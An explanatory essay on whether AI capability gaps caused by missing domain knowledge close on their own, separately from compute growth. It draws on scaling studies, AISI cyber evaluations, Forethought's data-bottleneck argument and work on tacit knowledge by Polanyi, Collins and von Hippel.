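# Whether AI capability gaps caused by missing knowledge, rather than by too little compute, close by themselves

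## What separates a knowledge gap from a compute gap

A capability gap is the difference between an AI system's performance on a task and a stated standard, such as a human expert's performance. Some gaps exist because the system has too little compute (computation), and others because it lacks domain knowledge, meaning the facts, procedures and judgement specific to a field or site. Compute for AI has grown along measured trends for years, and forecasters extend those trends to estimate when a shortage will end. Domain knowledge has no comparable measured trend, and people who study AI progress disagree about whether gaps in it also close, how soon, and who will pay to close them.

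Suppose the operators of a water-treatment plant ask two language models why a dosing pump keeps shutting down at night. One model reads the control program, follows the chain of safety switches, and hits its token limit two thirds of the way through the logs. The other finishes with most of its tokens unused and blames a sensor. It had no way of finding out that the night shift closes a certain valve by hand in cold weather, because nobody at the plant has written this down. A higher token limit would probably help the first model but not the second, which needed the shift supervisor to tell it about the valve.

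*Requesting Expert Reasoning* (2026) documents a real pair of failures much like this in an agent (a model that takes actions as well as answering) playing the video game Minecraft. The agent succeeded at every simple task but at only 10% of the difficult ones, and it never completed a chained task such as mining iron ore. Sometimes the language model that planned its actions had it mine stone with its bare hands, because the model lacked the rule that stone requires a pickaxe. Other plans had it collect wood in a desert, where it searched until time ran out. A longer look at the scene might have caught the desert mistake, but thought alone does not produce the pickaxe rule, because the rule is arbitrary.

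### Two inputs and a success rate

Write C for the compute a system has, K for the domain knowledge available to it, and P(C, K) for its success rate on a task. Compute comes in two forms. Training compute is what a developer spends on producing the model, and inference compute is what the finished model spends on a task, often counted in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. K covers whatever the training data contain, plus anything that a user or a search tool puts in front of the model. If S is the standard and the system now has C₀ and K₀, the gap is S − P(C₀, K₀), and it falls under one of these descriptions according to what would close it:

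- It is compute-limited if some larger amount of compute C₁ gives P(C₁, K₀) ≥ S.
- It is knowledge-limited if some larger body of knowledge K₁ gives P(C₀, K₁) ≥ S.
- It is mixed if neither change is enough alone but P(C₁, K₁) ≥ S.

C₁ has to be an amount of compute that somebody could plausibly use. Otherwise, almost any task with a checkable answer would count as compute-limited, since a system could try every possible answer until one passed. A gap can be both compute-limited and knowledge-limited. For example, a model that needs a theorem may be able to close the gap either by looking it up or by deriving it. Some gaps fit none of the descriptions, because today's learning methods cannot do the task at any realistic C and K, or because the task has no determinate answer.

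Knowledge and compute are not fully independent. Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values that store what a model has learned) multiplied by the number of training tokens, so at a fixed budget a bigger model is trained on less text. Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025), in *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, trained models of 40 million to 8 billion parameters under nine such budgets. Factual question-answering did best with larger models than the usual optimum, while writing code did best with more text. They suggest that facts compress badly and so take up room. A small model can therefore lack a fact that its training data contained. *ZGCM-1* (2026) reports that its 7.39-billion-parameter model trails much larger systems when answering from memory, although longer thinking and web search make up for many of the omissions. K therefore has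 to mean the knowledge available to a system, not the knowledge it retains, because what it retains also depends on C.

### Changing one input at a time

A low test score does not show whether a model lacks knowledge or compute. In *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared 16 models on 24 standard test sets and placed the tests on a continuum from recalling facts to reasoning with them. Most tasks need both, so accuracy alone cannot identify which one failed. To find out which input is lacking, researchers can change one, hold the other fixed, and see whether the score changes.

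The simplest test is to raise the token budget. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security company Irregular did this on hacking tasks, and AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports the results. Older models levelled off early, but models released in November 2025 kept improving, and about 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The models were given no new information with the larger budget, so the gap on those tasks at 10 million tokens was by definition a compute gap. AISI cautions that the result covers only hacking, and that measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, suggest some software engineering tasks behave differently.

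Extra reasoning helps little on questions of pure fact. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) had 14 models answer from memory, without search, at several levels of reasoning effort. OpenAI's o4-mini produced more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at high effort as at low, but its accuracy barely changed. GPT-5 gained three to five points on a set of multi-step questions when effort rose from low to medium, and nothing after that. On another set, GPT-5 mini's share of wrong answers rose by more than 15 points as its reasoning grew from about 300 to 3,300 tokens. Across the models, much of the increase in wrong answers came from questions they had declined to answer at lower effort.

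These models are a year or more old, but Zhao and colleagues also give an argument that does not depend on the model. Some facts, such as a stranger's birthday, do not follow from any general pattern. Whatever a model knows about such a fact after training is stored in its parameters. Further thinking only processes what is stored there, which cannot add information about the fact. So P(C, K₀) has a ceiling as inference compute grows, and if that ceiling is below S, no token budget is enough to reach S. The argument stops applying once the model can search or experiment. For example, a Minecraft agent that punches a rock and sees that nothing happens has used compute to gain knowledge.

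Putting the relevant documents in the prompt raises K directly. *CL-bench* (2026) pairs tasks with documents whose material is very obscure or absent from the public internet. Without the documents, GPT-5.1 at a high reasoning setting solved 0.9% of 1,000 sampled tasks. This is good evidence that the model needed the documents, but the gap is knowledge-limited only if the score with them also reaches the standard.

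A hint at the failed step is more precise than a stack of documents, because an expert finds where the attempt went wrong and supplies only what was missing there. In *Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough*, Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026) ran a careful version of this test on eight models of 14 billion parameters or fewer, using competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. They stopped wrong attempts at four points, from 20% to 90% of the way through, and let the model continue several times from each. The value of a stopping point s, V(s), is the share of continuations that reach the correct answer. They call the problem an execution bottleneck if V(s) is above zero, since the model can still reach the answer unaided, and a knowledge bottleneck if V(s) is zero.

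At each point, the researchers inserted a nudge to reconsider, a short piece of relevant information that did not give the answer away, or information meant for an unrelated problem. At knowledge bottlenecks, the irrelevant information helped little, the nudge helped modestly, and the relevant information helped a good deal more. The small effect of the irrelevant information rules out the possibility that any interruption would have worked as well. Knowledge bottlenecks were also considerably more common in science than in mathematics, as one would expect if the labels reflect a real difference.

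Without such controls, the gain from a hint can make a knowledge gap look larger than it is. In *Memphis* (2026), an agent called Sol had to get lamps made on a budget in a simulation. A hint about where to buy parts, who could wire them and which stands worked well raised its mean from 1.0 lamps per trial (95% interval 0.0 to 2.6) to 9.2 (7.4 to 11.2). The hint mattered most for the stands. Without it, Sol had turned down folding stands after comparing their price with that of an electrical part instead of with the budget. Sol had the relevant numbers but weighed them badly, so some of the gain probably came from help with reasoning.

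*From Anomalies to Failures* (2026) used an empty retry note as its control. On customer-service tasks, every hint drawn from an analysis of the failed attempt beat the empty note. On web research, the success rate stayed low even with hints, probably because many of the failed attempts had never found the evidence needed for the answer.

Fine-tuning, which means continuing a model's training on examples from the domain, suits knowledge too bulky or too diffuse for a prompt, such as the records of a thousand repairs. It also uses some compute and may teach the model little beyond the expected form of an answer, so a fair test includes a second model fine-tuned on the same volume of unrelated material. Roberts and colleagues did something comparable from the start of training. At their smallest compute budget, they raised the share of code in the data from about 11% to more than 80%, which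 improved performance on code more than moving to the next larger budget with the ordinary mixture did.

Comparing model generations is the weakest of the tests, though often the only one an outsider can run. A new generation usually has more compute, different data and better algorithms, so the comparison can show that a gap has narrowed but not why. The exception is when a developer trains models of several sizes on the same data mixture, as Roberts and colleagues did.

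### A worked diagnosis

The success rates below are invented. The standard is 80% for every task, and the model makes 50 attempts in each cell.

| Condition | Tracing a fault through long logs | Completing a firm's own safety form | Tuning an ageing furnace | Planning a plant shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As it stands | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Ten times the tokens | 82% | 22% | 20% | 36% |
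| Relevant documents in the prompt | 22% | 82% | 28% | 40% |
| Irrelevant documents of equal length | 20% | 20% | 18% | 20% |
| Expert's hint at the failed step | 30% | 84% | 82% | 46% |
| Fine-tuning on domain data | 24% | 84% | 48% | 42% |
| Next model generation | 86% | 26% | 24% | 52% |
| Documents and ten times the tokens | 84% | 84% | 30% | 82% |

The log-tracing gap is a compute gap. More tokens alone bring the model above 80%, and adding documents makes no difference. The safety form shows the opposite pattern, and its knowledge gap is the easy kind to close because the missing rules are already written down.

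On the furnace task, documents raise the model's score from 20% to 28%, but with 50 attempts per condition the standard error of that difference is about 8.5 points, so the increase may be chance. The expert's hint raises the score to 82%. The gap is therefore caused by missing knowledge that isn't in the documents. Presumably the person who has run the furnace for twenty years has it, and fine-tuning on that person's recorded adjustments recovers some of it.

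The gap on the shutdown plan is partly one of knowledge and partly one of compute. Extra tokens add 16 points and documents add 20, which would bring the score to 56% if the effects simply added up, but together they bring it to 82%. The model needs both the plant's procedures and enough tokens to work through them. A forecaster who saw only the next generation's result would know that the score had risen to 52%, but not which input caused the rise.

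### How the diagnosis goes wrong

A model can fail a long task before it reaches the specialist part. If it reaches that part with probability q and then completes it with probability r, its overall success rate is q × r, which is zero when q is zero, whatever r is. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's model got stuck in the ordinary office-computing sections of Cooling Tower, a simulated network for testing attacks on industrial equipment, so its failure does not show weakness in the industrial sections. Starting the model at the specialist part would measure r by itself.

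Small samples produce a similar error. Lee and colleagues used eight continuations per stopping point in the larger part of their experiment. A model that would succeed 5% of the time has a 66% chance of failing all eight (0.95 to the eighth power), so a rule that equates V(s) = 0 with missing knowledge would misclassify most such cases. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the label describes what a model can reach in practice with limited effort.

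A model may also hold a fact and fail to produce it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) found that leading models could not directly recall 26–34% of the facts tested, and that the figure fell to 11–12% when the models could think before answering. Failures of recall made up more than 70% of GPT-5.2's errors. Adding a document to the prompt would also fix these errors, so a tester who tried only that would wrongly conclude that the model lacked the knowledge. These results are compatible with the flat curves of Zhao and colleagues, who note that switching thinking on can still help, but that the gains from further thinking level off. Models probably recover most of the facts they can early in their thinking.

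Hints and documents can fail to help for reasons unrelated to their content. Lee and colleagues found that smaller models make poorer use of relevant information, so a lack of improvement may mean that the model could not apply what it was given. *KnowledgeBerg* (2026) tests whether models can completely cover a bounded body of knowledge and reason over it. It found failures of completeness, awareness and application, which extra computation at inference reduced but did not eliminate. That pattern looks more like a mixed gap than a simple lack of facts.

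A model may also fail where nobody could have done better. *BehaviorBench* (2026) asks models to predict people's decisions from records of their past behaviour, and includes additional tests with much better-structured information than a model would normally get. If scores stay low even then, the cause may be a hidden constraint on the person, an ambiguous label or a case that is simply hard. Scoring rules also add noise. *Frugal Knowledge Graph Construction with Local LLMs* (2026) sorts 124 questions that all eight of its models failed, and attributes 51.6% of them to facts absent from training and 14.5% to mismatched wording, such as "NBC" where the answer key had the network's full name. It classifies another 25.8% as numerical reasoning, although many of those questions asked for dates, which are also facts.

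### What kind of knowledge, and what kind of data

How to supply missing knowledge to an AI system depends on where that knowledge is. Published knowledge is in textbooks, standards and papers, and a search tool or a longer prompt will often supply it. Proprietary knowledge is also written down, but its owner controls access. *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), an analysis by the research organisation Forethought, calls such data a company's "moat", since sharing it with an AI developer may help the company's competitors.

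Site-specific knowledge is knowledge of one plant, office or network. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) discusses industrial control systems, the computers and controllers that run physical processes. It distinguishes knowing the protocol a controller uses from understanding the machinery well enough to break it. Office work also requires site-specific knowledge. AISI's *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems*, based on expert interviews in 2025, lists difficulty learning on the job and absorbing the context of a particular role among the remaining limits.

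Tacit knowledge is know-how that people have not written down, or cannot fully write down, and that others learn mainly through practice and contact with those who have it. *A Survey on Large Language Models for Automated Planning* (2025) observes that much of what people learn from handling the physical world is never fully written down, so it is largely missing from training data. Forethought expects that, to learn skills specific to one role, an AI system would have to shadow the one person who does the job, as an apprentice would.

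These kinds of knowledge overlap. A plant's wiring diagrams are site-specific and proprietary, while the skill of restarting its oldest pump is site-specific and tacit. This matters in practice because the company can sell the diagrams in an afternoon, but not the skill.

For a developer, the same problem is a shortage of data. Forethought, crediting Herbie Bradley, divides such shortages into quantity, quality and coverage. In a quantity shortage, the developer needs more of what it already has, such as encyclopedia articles or coding exercises at the same level. In a quality shortage, the data show the right skill, but at too low a standard, and expert solutions to hard problems would help. In a coverage shortage, the skill or fact does not appear in the data at all. One of Forethought's examples is a data set full of finished financial spreadsheets with no record of anyone building one.

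Most knowledge-limited gaps exist because the training data doesn't cover what the model needs to learn. More of the same data will not close them, since even an enormous data set can lack the procedure that matters, as the spreadsheet example shows. How much poor coverage hurts depends on sample efficiency, meaning how little data a learner needs to acquire a skill. Current training methods need a lot. Forethought points out that models mastered the Transformer, the design behind most language models, from millions of posts, tutorials and pieces of code that used it, rather than from the paper that introduced it. Adding one manual to the training data may therefore achieve little, even where putting the same manual in the prompt would be enough.

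### Two meanings of "on its own timeline"

The claim that a knowledge gap will close "on its own timeline" can mean that it closes without anyone deliberately closing it. It can also mean that it closes on a schedule independent of the compute trend. Let T be the date on which the gap closes, g the growth rate of compute, and I the effort that somebody directs at supplying the missing knowledge. In the sense of unaided closing, T arrives even if I is zero. In the sense of an independent schedule, T stays where it is when g changes. Neither implies the other, and all the combinations occur:

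| | The date moves with compute | The date does not move with compute |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody sets out to close the gap | A larger general model retains an obscure fact that was in its training text all along | A manufacturer puts its manuals online to save on customer support |
| Somebody sets out to close it | An AI company buys more expert demonstrations whenever it trains a larger model | An attacker spends two years studying one plant |

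The attacker's two years are an example of adversarial investment, the money and effort that attackers or rival states put into acquiring a capability others want to keep from them. When this investment closes a gap, the gap has closed on its own schedule but not by itself.

People who argue about AI progress often disagree about which cell a gap belongs in. In the Asterisk debate *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that AI systems can learn to handle unusual cases, but will often have to do so inside real organisations doing real tasks, which limits the speed. Ajeya Cotra asks whether more capable systems might carry over what they learn in fields where data are easy to collect. If such transfer improves with scale, many gaps belong in the top left cell, but if it does not, someone has to collect the data.

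### Why forecasters care

Whether a gap comes from missing knowledge or too little compute determines which forecasting method makes sense. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, argues that extrapolating past progress often works better for tasks that AI can already do at some minimal level. For tasks it cannot do at all, he prefers to estimate the compute, data and algorithms the task requires. He includes as much training data as a person sees while learning among the ingredients that should suffice for human-level performance, and he thinks that much data is already available for most tasks. This assumption is doubtful for tasks that training data covers poorly, such as operating a furnace, since no data set contains an operator's working life.

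Past experience gives some support for expecting more compute to keep closing capability gaps. In *Understanding AI Trajectories*, Heitmann, Hinrichsen and colleagues reviewed the limits of AI systems as of September 2025 and concluded that growing compute had driven much of the progress on those limits. They were uncertain how much of the remaining progress would require fundamental research instead.

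When compute is the limit, we can estimate how long a gap will last from how fast token budgets grow. AISI found that success on its hacking tasks rose by about the same amount each time the token budget doubled. If each doubling adds six points and a model is 30 points short, five doublings close the gap. That takes five years if affordable budgets double every year, and two and a half if they double every six months. A forecaster who mistakes such a gap for a knowledge gap will expect it to last too long, and AISI warns that a model with 5% success at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, enough to cross a threshold that matters for security. Treating a knowledge gap as a compute gap leads to a predicted date that has no basis. On the invented furnace task, ten times the tokens added no points, so the date can't be calculated from doublings and depends on when somebody talks to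 the operator.

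## Three views on whether a knowledge gap closes by itself

Some people expect missing knowledge to hold AI back only briefly because learning algorithms will improve until a new job takes very little data to learn. Others expect the same because companies, or attackers, will pay for whatever knowledge is missing. Critics answer that some know-how takes an unpredictable time to acquire, whoever pays. Some hold more than one of these views. Forethought, for example, argues both that algorithms will improve and that companies will pay.

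### General progress closes knowledge gaps too

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), the computer scientist Richard Sutton reviewed 70 years of AI research and found the same sequence in several fields. Researchers build their knowledge of a subject into their systems, which always helps at first. Then progress levels off, and the breakthrough comes from a general method, search or learning, that uses far more computation. The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on deep search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of chess. In a speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of phonemes and the vocal tract.

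Sutton argues that researchers plan as if the computation available to them were fixed, even though its cost falls exponentially. If it were fixed, adding human knowledge would be one of the few ways to improve a system. But over a period only slightly longer than a typical project, much more computation becomes available, and methods that can use it overtake the rest. He concludes that developers should build agents "that can discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered".

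Sutton's argument is about knowledge that programmers write into a system, which is narrower than K, the knowledge available to it. A modern speech recogniser contains no rules written by linguists, but it learned from recordings that people had to make, and Sutton himself mentions the huge training sets. A Go program could produce its own examples by playing against itself because a computer can apply the rules of Go perfectly, but nobody has such rules for how an ageing furnace behaves. Sutton's history is good evidence that experts don't need to explain their field to a machine, but it doesn't show where the examples will come from in a field that has none.

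Forethought's essay of September 2026 addresses that problem. Together with Sutton's history, its argument runs as follows:

1. Given enough compute, a general learning method outperforms a system into which experts have written their knowledge.
2. People learn jobs from very little data, so learning algorithms far more sample-efficient than today's are possible.
3. Once AI systems match people at AI research, they will find such algorithms, working mostly on digital tasks inside a data centre.
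4. A learning algorithm developed on one kind of task usually works on very different kinds, even though a network trained on one kind does badly at the others.
5. AI will then need about as much data to learn a job as a person does, or less, and the data can be just as messy.
6. Companies could collect that much data in a few months.

The conclusion is that a lack of data about most jobs will delay their automation without preventing it.

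On the second premise, Forethought estimates that today's language models learn from five to six orders of magnitude more tokens than a person processes in a lifetime. Erdil argues from the human brain that a better algorithm must exist. The brain performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second, and a 30-year-old has lived for about 10⁹ seconds, so about 10²⁴ operations are enough to train a brain. The largest AI training runs passed that figure around 2023. Erdil also thinks developers can get a lifetime's worth of data for most tasks, and so concludes that what they lack is the algorithm.

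Erdil roughly estimates the probability that AI developers will find the brain's algorithm by 2030. Evolution found it using at most about 10⁴⁵ operations, and developers have so far used between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰. He assumes the search is equally likely to succeed at each order of magnitude in between. If the total number of operations grows a thousandfold by 2030, the search will cover three of the 15 to 19 remaining orders, giving a chance of about 20%. He halves this to 10% because the model may be wrong, then says the true figure should be significantly higher, since developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more training. The estimate shows that the date is uncertain even for someone who accepts the premise.

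Forethought's case depends mostly on the fourth premise. The learning algorithm AlphaZero mastered both chess and Go, although a network trained on chess cannot play Go. Engineers developed the Transformer for text, and it later worked for images, audio and robot control. Human learning evolved for life on the savanna, and people now use it for string theory. Forethought argues that AI companies should do better than evolution because they can test whether an algorithm transfers to new tasks. They can develop it on mathematics and code, try it on accounting software and a few physical jobs, and repeat until it works on all of them.

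These examples show that an algorithm can work in a new field, but not all of them show that it needs little data there. The Transformer architecture learned to handle images by training on very large collections of them. Human learning is the only example that shows both, and it is difficult to compare with AI training. *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article on the news site Transformer, notes that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, with far less data than the self-driving company Waymo needed. But those hours come after more than a decade of watching objects move and people cross roads. An AI system with equally broad earlier training might also learn quickly, if that training covered the right things.

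Forethought accepts that the third premise may not come true smoothly. There is little data on research judgement, though plenty on code, so automating AI research may itself have to wait for data. Early automated researchers would also understand their own inventions less well than current methods, because they would rely on a mass of human writing that exists only for current methods. Forethought calls this handicap a "paradigm tax". Developers also now use human experts to improve their data, and those experts will be less help once AI surpasses them.

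Forethought thinks these problems would slow an intelligence explosion (a period in which AI systems rapidly improve AI) but would not stop it accelerating. Suppose one step of progress would take four months and the next would take one. If these problems make each step take 50% longer, the steps take six months and a month and a half, so the second is still four times as fast as the first. This assumes the slowdown stays roughly constant from step to step. To cancel the acceleration in this example, the problems would have to make the second step take six times as long, rather than 1.5 times. Forethought would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the total time.

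In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) objects that even an efficient learner needs data, and that for most tasks the relevant data does not exist, so no gain in sample efficiency would help. The internet holds plenty of writing about jobs but few records of the steps involved in doing them. Reed compares training on it to teaching AlphaZero with chess commentary instead of games. Code is an exception because the programmer's product is itself text. For most other work, he thinks developers have as little to train on as they would for coding if the internet had never existed.

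Reed also doubts that simulation can supply the missing knowledge. Developers cannot simulate a task they do not understand, and without real outcomes they cannot tell whether a system has improved. He points out that human maintainers would reject almost half of the software fixes that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a test of programming. Some information, such as what customers will prefer, does not exist until they choose. He applies the same reasoning to learning algorithms, since researchers who have only digital problems cannot tell which algorithm would work best on non-digital ones.

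Forethought's best reply is that a person starting a job has no data set either. A new plant operator watches, asks questions, tries things and gets corrected, and a learner with human sample efficiency could do the same. Let t₀ be the date when such an algorithm arrives, N the number of examples it needs for a particular job, and r the rate at which access to the workplace supplies them. The gap then closes at

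T = t₀ + N/r.

General progress brings t₀ nearer and reduces N. Reed is right that the gap never closes if r is zero, but r is above zero wherever somebody lets the system watch and ask questions. So Forethought's argument shows that closing this kind of knowledge gap may come to require little help, not that the gap closes unaided. It leaves open who will provide that help.

### Someone will pay for the knowledge

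The commercial version of this view has four premises:

1. An AI system that can do a job is worth far more than it costs to collect the knowledge the system lacks.
2. People who do the job can supply that knowledge in a reasonable time.
3. They and their employers will agree to supply it, if the price is high enough or the terms protect their business.
4. Once a model has learned a skill, copying it costs almost nothing.

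If all four hold, the gap closes even if compute stops growing, and money and contracts determine when. AI companies already pay for expert work on a large scale. Forethought cites reports that OpenAI paid more than 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build financial models as training data. Mercor, a marketplace for such work, reportedly reached annualised gross revenue of about $2 billion by mid-2026, though Forethought warns that such figures overstate how much expert work goes into the best models. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, told the site Transformer that "the market economy will find a way". Transformer reports that AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on outside data and tens of billions on compute.

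Forethought imagines collecting the data in four months by having 1,000 people in each job record their screens and wear head cameras. That is about 333 years of work per job, though Forethought gives the figure as 300. This is a lot of experience to learn from when a whole trade shares the knowledge. For example, if a fault occurs once every ten years at an average plant, 333 plant-years should contain about 33 examples.

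Pooling recordings helps much less with knowledge specific to one site. Four months of recording at a single plant has only about a 3% chance of capturing a fault that occurs there once a decade, and the other 999 recordings do not help if the fault comes from that plant's own piping. Recordings made in summer would not show the night shift closing a valve in cold weather. Forethought accepts that shadowing one person would take longer than pooling recordings, but does not say how much longer.

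Even shared skills may be harder to buy than the arithmetic suggests. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds training environments for AI developers, told Transformer that only a limited number of top specialists are available to hire, and that working too fast produces "slop". Reed expects that even if every employee at the chipmaker TSMC, for example, wore a camera and explained what they were doing, the first attempt to train on the recordings would fail. He thinks developers would need time to learn how to use such data, and that frictions like these could add several years.

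Companies may refuse to sell data at all if it gives them an advantage over competitors. Forethought notes that the most successful pitch to business customers today is a promise never to train on their data, but it gives two reasons why this might change. First, AI trained on the data could create so much value across the economy that a developer could pay a firm more than its expected future profits, perhaps in the developer's own shares. Second, a firm could keep its advantage by letting a developer train a model that works only inside that firm.

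Forethought tests the first reason on an invented sandwich industry. Bread Corp, Butter Corp and Cheese Corp each earn $1 a year. If all three sell their data, the industry's profits rise to $9. If only Bread and Butter sell, profits rise to $5, but Cheese owns the one scarce input and takes $4 of that. Bread and Butter are left with $1 between them, down from $2. A sale by all three is unstable, since at least one firm gets no more than $3 and could earn $4 by holding out. All three would be better off if they agreed to sell together and split the gains, but they may not manage it. Forethought is unsure how realistic the example is, and also thinks some chief executives would refuse to sell because they want to keep running their own business.

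The exclusive deal avoids this problem, because no firm's data ends up with its rivals. Forethought finds it the more convincing of the two reasons. But exclusive deals give up most of the benefit of cheap copying, because if every firm has its own private model, the gap closes one firm at a time and each model learns from less data than a shared one would. The deals may still fail if staff resist training their replacements or firms distrust the developer. Forethought is less worried about privacy law, since companies already share sensitive data with cloud providers and could train a model on their own machines.

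Its final argument is that once one firm in a competitive industry adopts AI, the others soon have to do the same. Forethought guesses that in such industries AI would learn to do most of the work within a year of an intelligence explosion. Some of the industrial sites that matter most for security, such as those run by municipal water companies, would not face this pressure because they have no competitors.

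The premise about copying comes from the economics of ideas. Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, calls a good "non-rival" if one person's use of it does not limit anyone else's. A design for a disk drive is non-rival. If A stands for the design and X for the factories and workers that use it, output F satisfies

F(A, λX) = λF(A, X),

so a firm that doubles its factories and workers doubles its output without paying for the design again. A skill in a human body is different, because its owner can only be in one place at a time, and teaching a second person costs as much as teaching the first.

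An experienced operator's judgement is a skill, not a design, so it is rival in Romer's terms. But if an AI system can learn that judgement at all, it becomes non-rival, because a trained network is a file and many copies can run at once. This gives the payment view a good reason to expect large investments in teaching a skill to the first model. The owner may still be able to exclude others from using it. Romer treats that ability as a separate property, which depends on law and on technology such as encryption.

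The security version of the argument replaces employers with attackers:

1. Some attackers value a capability, such as sabotaging power plants, enough to pay for the missing knowledge.
2. They do not need the owner's consent, because they can steal documents, recruit insiders or buy the same equipment and experiment on it.
3. Once they have put the knowledge into a tool or a model, copying it is cheap.
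4. Only one supplier needs to succeed for others to obtain the capability.

The last premise is strong if attackers work independently. If each of 20 groups has a 5% chance of success in a given year, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. But if all 20 are stuck on the same problem, such as having no plant to practise on, their chances are not independent, and the group may do little better than one member. The capability also has to spread. Von Hippel (1994), in *"Sticky Information" and the Locus of Problem Solving*, quotes the economist Kenneth Arrow's observation that any buyer of information can destroy the seller's monopoly by reproducing it. That makes leaks likely once a supplier sells, but it also gives a state reason to keep what it has learned to itself, so the gap may close for one government years before it closes for anybody else.

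Critics can object that knowledge of one plant is worthless at the next, so there is nothing to copy. Von Hippel makes a related point about incentives. If solving n future problems will require a piece of information, the incentive to make it easy to transfer is n times as large as if only one problem required it. An attacker who follows this logic will study a controller sold to thousands of plants before studying the pipes of any one of them. The best reply is that a state at war may care so much about one plant that it doesn't need to reuse what it learns. This reply works for a rich state with a specific target, but much less well for criminals, who have to earn back their costs.

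### Some knowledge cannot be bought to a schedule

The opposing view accepts that people pay for knowledge, and questions what they get and when:

1. Skilled people follow rules that they cannot state.
2. Such skill passes from one person to another by example and contact, so a buyer cannot receive it as a document.
3. Neither side knows in advance which details matter or how many attempts the buyer will need.
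4. People who want a result prefer the route that needs the cheapest information, so some expensive knowledge attracts no buyers.

Spending may therefore close a knowledge gap, but no one can predict when, and some gaps will stay open because nobody tries to close them.

The first two premises come from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi. In *The Tacit Dimension*, he starts from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". In an earlier book, from which von Hippel quotes, he argued that a skilled performer follows rules without knowing them as rules. Swimmers, for example, stay afloat partly because they never completely empty their lungs, though most of them probably don't know this. Polanyi reasoned that if nobody can write down how to practice an art, it can pass only from master to apprentice.

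This was once a strong argument that machines could not take over such work, but it is weaker now. Erdil recalls an influential 2013 economics paper by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, who assumed that a computer can do only what a programmer can specify as a procedure. Neural networks have since learned many tasks from examples, as Polanyi's apprentice does, without anyone writing the procedure. So a skill may be automated even if its operator cannot explain it. The remaining difficulty is getting the right examples to the learner.

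How hard that is depends on why the knowledge is tacit. The sociologist Harry Collins has studied the question since the 1970s, mostly by watching physicists try to copy one another's experiments. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, distinguishes five kinds of tacit knowledge. He had laboratory visits in mind, but the same kinds also suggest what a camera would and would not pick up:

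| Collins's kind | Why the written account fails | What a recording could give an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Concealed | The expert hides a trick, or the journal has no room for it | The trick, if the expert performs it on camera |
| Mismatched salience | Each side attends to different details, so the learner does not ask and the expert does not mention the one that matters | The detail, if a camera or sensor happens to cover it |
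| Ostensive | Words and pictures cannot replace pointing, showing or feeling | Sights and sounds, but not touch |
| Unrecognised | The expert does something important without realising it | The habit, mixed up with others that make no difference |
| Uncognised | People do it without knowing how, as when they speak their native language | Examples, from which a model may learn if there are enough |

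The last kind is not always an obstacle, since language models write grammatical sentences although nobody has fully stated the rules of grammar. Collins's original theory, in *The TEA Set* (1974), was stronger. It held that all knowledge rests partly on rules that may be impossible to formulate even in principle. In his example, an algebra student has to know that x means the same in chalk as in print, but not the same in every equation. A model trained on enough algebra handles x correctly without anyone completing the list of rules. However, this depends on a vast supply of written algebra, and most laboratory techniques have no equivalent supply.

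In his 1974 paper, Collins studied laboratories that were trying to build a new kind of gas laser, which a Canadian defence laboratory had announced in 1970. The equipment was small and fairly cheap, and anyone who had built the simpler version could build another in a few days. The journals contained very good instructions, but Collins recalls in Physics Today's *Q&A* that nobody succeeded without having spent time in a laboratory that already had a working laser.

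His study of sapphire shows how hard it is to predict how long a gap will take to close. Physicists at Moscow State University claimed for about 20 years that they had measured exceptionally high quality factors, up to 400 million, in sapphire crystals. The quality factor expresses how slowly a crystal stops ringing once it is set vibrating. Nobody outside Moscow had got above about 50 million. In 1998, physicists from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow, and one of the Russians then worked in Glasgow for a week, but neither visit produced a high measurement. The Glasgow group then tried 20 ways of suspending a crystal the Russian had left behind, without success. When they wrote to him, he checked his notebooks and found that the crystal was worse than he had said. He returned in June 1999 with another one, and after another week of working together they measured a value above 100 million.

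This case can also be read as support for the payment view. Collins attributes only part of the 20-year delay to tacit knowledge, since Western physicists also had weak ties with Russian colleagues and suspected that the Russian crystals were special. Once the two groups began to visit each other, success took about a year. But in January 1999 the Glasgow physicists could not tell that they were five months from success, because their results looked the same as if the method would never work. Collins concludes more generally that tacit knowledge makes it hard to predict how much time and effort copying a result will take. He thinks the difficulty eventually passes, because scientists come to understand what they were doing and someone builds equipment that works without special skill.

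Von Hippel, who studies innovation at MIT, offers a broader concept than tacit knowledge. He defines the stickiness of a piece of information as the extra cost of moving it to a particular place in a form that a particular person can use. He treats tacit information as one kind of sticky information. Information may also be sticky because there is a lot of it, because its owner charges for it, or because the person who wants it lacks the background to understand it.

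These costs can be large even when everybody cooperates. Von Hippel cites economist David Teece's study of 26 projects that transferred technology between countries. Passing on the know-how, not counting equipment and blueprints, took between 2% and 59% of total project costs, with an average of 19%. That average would not discourage a determined buyer, but the wide range makes it hard to set a budget or a date.

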